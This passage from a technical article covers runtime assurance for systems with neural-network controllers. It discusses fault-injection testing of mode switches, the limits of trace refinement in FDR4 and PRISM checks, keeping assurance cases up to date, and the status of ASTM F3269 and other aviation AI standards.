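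A runtime monitor can also check properties that span several cycles, such as "every alarm leads to a switch within five cycles", including those that invariant proofs don't cover. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* presents an architecture that uses the R2U2 monitor to check temporal and probabilistic properties, and gives initial results for a neural network that tracks a centreline.

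The checks are most useful when a tester injects failures during mode changes. In the pendulum and rover experiments, the push and the thrown box both struck while the network was in control, so they provide little evidence about a failure halfway through a switch. The satellite's six modes allow 30 changes from one mode to another. Failing each of the seven units at the start, in the middle and in the final cycle of each change gives 30 × 7 × 3 = 630 tests, which a simulator can run overnight. After each step, a script can compare the real mode variables with those the Event-B model predicts.

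The proof about cascades didn't depend on earlier failures, but real code often keeps state that the model leaves out, such as timers that are never reset or half-finished power-up sequences. Some tests with two or three failures in a row are therefore worth running even after a complete proof. Other useful faults to inject are a fallback that never reports ready, a lost acknowledgement, and a learned controller that stops responding just as it regains control.

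### Keep the proofs current

A review covers one version of the system, and engineers will change the system later. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that keeps an assurance case up to date through design, operation and later modifications. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. They have built only the design-time part, and their example, a robot that inspects a nuclear store, has no learned component. But the robot's supervisor, called a safety wrapper, has the kind of mode logic a runtime-assurance architecture needs. It sets the speed to 2 on a normal patrol, to 1 when radiation passes a warning level, and to 0 above a critical level.

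To check mode switching, they compare traces, which are sequences of visible events such as radiation readings and speed commands. The specification permits a trace only if each reading is followed immediately by the correct speed command. The model checker FDR4 then tests whether

```
traces(wrapper)  ⊆  traces(specification)
```

Trace refinement limits what a system may do but never requires it to do anything. A wrapper that sends the wrong speed would fail the check, but one that does nothing passes because its only trace is the empty one, which every specification permits. A wrapper that reads a critical level and then freezes also passes, because that reading alone is the start of a permitted trace. Similarly, an Event-B proof about an event can succeed even if the event's guard is never true and so the event never occurs.

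Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore also check that the wrapper can't deadlock, which excludes both of these cases but not a wrapper that accepts steering requests forever and never takes a reading. A stricter comparison, failures refinement, also considers which events a system may refuse. With the printed specification, it would catch the frozen wrapper but not the one that ignores readings, because the specification lets an implementation choose which kinds of event to accept. To catch that one too, the specification would have to require the wrapper to accept a reading whenever it has no speed command to send.

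The result must then be added to the assurance case. A plug-in does this automatically for a second model checker, PRISM, which computes probabilities. When someone saves the property file, the plug-in runs PRISM and generates an argument with one claim per property, each linked to its formula and result. People link the FDR4 results, including the mode-switch check, by hand. The plug-in responds to changes in the property file but not in the model, so an engineer could edit the model and leave an outdated result in the assurance case. A simple protection is to store a fingerprint of the model, specification and tool version with every result, and to reject any result whose fingerprint no longer matches.

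Two models of the same machine can also be inconsistent, as the robot's are. In the FDR4 specification, the speed command comes immediately after the reading, but in the printed PRISM model, the wrapper and the navigation software take their steps in random order. If the robot takes a critical reading on patrol and has enough battery, it has an even chance of driving to the next waypoint before the wrapper reacts, and the next reading then replaces the critical one. An assurance case that cites both models needs evidence about which one describes the real scheduler.

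The text describing a formula can also be wrong. One PRISM property is described as guaranteeing that critical radiation always triggers an emergency stop, but the formula requires such a stop in every mission. A correct wrapper fails this property because most missions never encounter critical radiation.

For a runtime-assurance architecture, the following changes oblige someone to redo part of the work.

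| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| retraining, if the proof treats the network as a black box | no proof, but measure again how often the fallback engages, and any error rate measured with the old network |
| retraining, if the proof is about the network itself | the query to the network verifier |
| brakes, tyres, motor or load | the bounds *A* and *B*, then the recoverable set and the switching condition if either bound is worse |
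| fallback's control law | the recoverable set and everything derived from it |
| processor, schedule or hypervisor settings | the isolation tests and delay measurements, then the switching condition if the delay has grown |
| sensor or its software | the error bound and the search for shared faults |
| a component behind an unchanged interface | the proofs about that component |
| a mode, a transition or a response to a failure | the entry conditions, gluing invariants, deadlock-freeness and variant |

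The first row assumes the new network has the same inputs, outputs and access to the hardware as the old one. If the new network needs a faster chip or another camera, the rows for those changes also apply.

### What the aviation standards require

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, covers this architecture in aviation. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time, and it is meant to let developers upgrade that function after certification with few changes to the approval. Developers derive requirements from the standard, add them to the larger system's specification and verify them by accepted engineering practice. Formal proof is one way to verify them, but the standard's published scope doesn't mention proof as a condition.

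*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) explains the reasoning of the group that revised the standard. The paper predates the final vote, so details may differ from the published standard. The trusted components need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a flight controller would require level A, the strictest, so do its supervisor and fallback. At every operating point, the design must include a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer has to add it or forbid operation there. When several monitors disagree, the supervisor must still make one unambiguous choice.

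The working group also discussed whether the supervisor should check that a fallback is available and intact before selecting it. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend this check, but the group left it out of the component requirements because it considered the check too specific to each implementation. In the alarm example, the variable `ready` represented this condition and caused all of the difficulty. ASTM also excludes the integration of hardware and software from the standard's scope, so other parts of the development process must cover much of the work on isolation and shared faults. An appendix to the standard gives an example of timing and latency requirements.

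The joint standard for machine learning in aircraft is unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aerospace standards, are developing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, and a public consultation on the draft ran until mid-September. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) indicates that the draft standard includes formal methods. A separate report on reinforcement learning, the method that trained the rover's network, is due in June 2027.

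European regulation is at a similar stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency outlined its approach to a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). In response to the EU's AI Act, it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in notice 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. The third issue of the agency's technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, is also still a proposal. A developer seeking approval for a learned controller today can use F3269-21 for the architecture, but has only draft specifications and guidance for the network.

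### Systems that have flown

Flight experience supports the architecture more than any particular proof. The F-16's ground-collision system has saved an aircraft, but in that system a human pilot fills the role of the learned controller. Between 2015 and 2017, NASA developed a runtime-assurance architecture for small drones, with several monitors covering ground collisions, geofences and forced landings. That work led to the first version of the ASTM standard in October 2017.

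A closer example comes from Suresh Kannan, one of the standard's contributors. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, whose controller uses a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differs from its model. The fallback is a human safety pilot who takes over when the aircraft behaves incorrectly. The arrangement has been flight-tested, but they give no proof that the switch happens in time, and a recoverable set is hard to define when it depends on a person's reactions.
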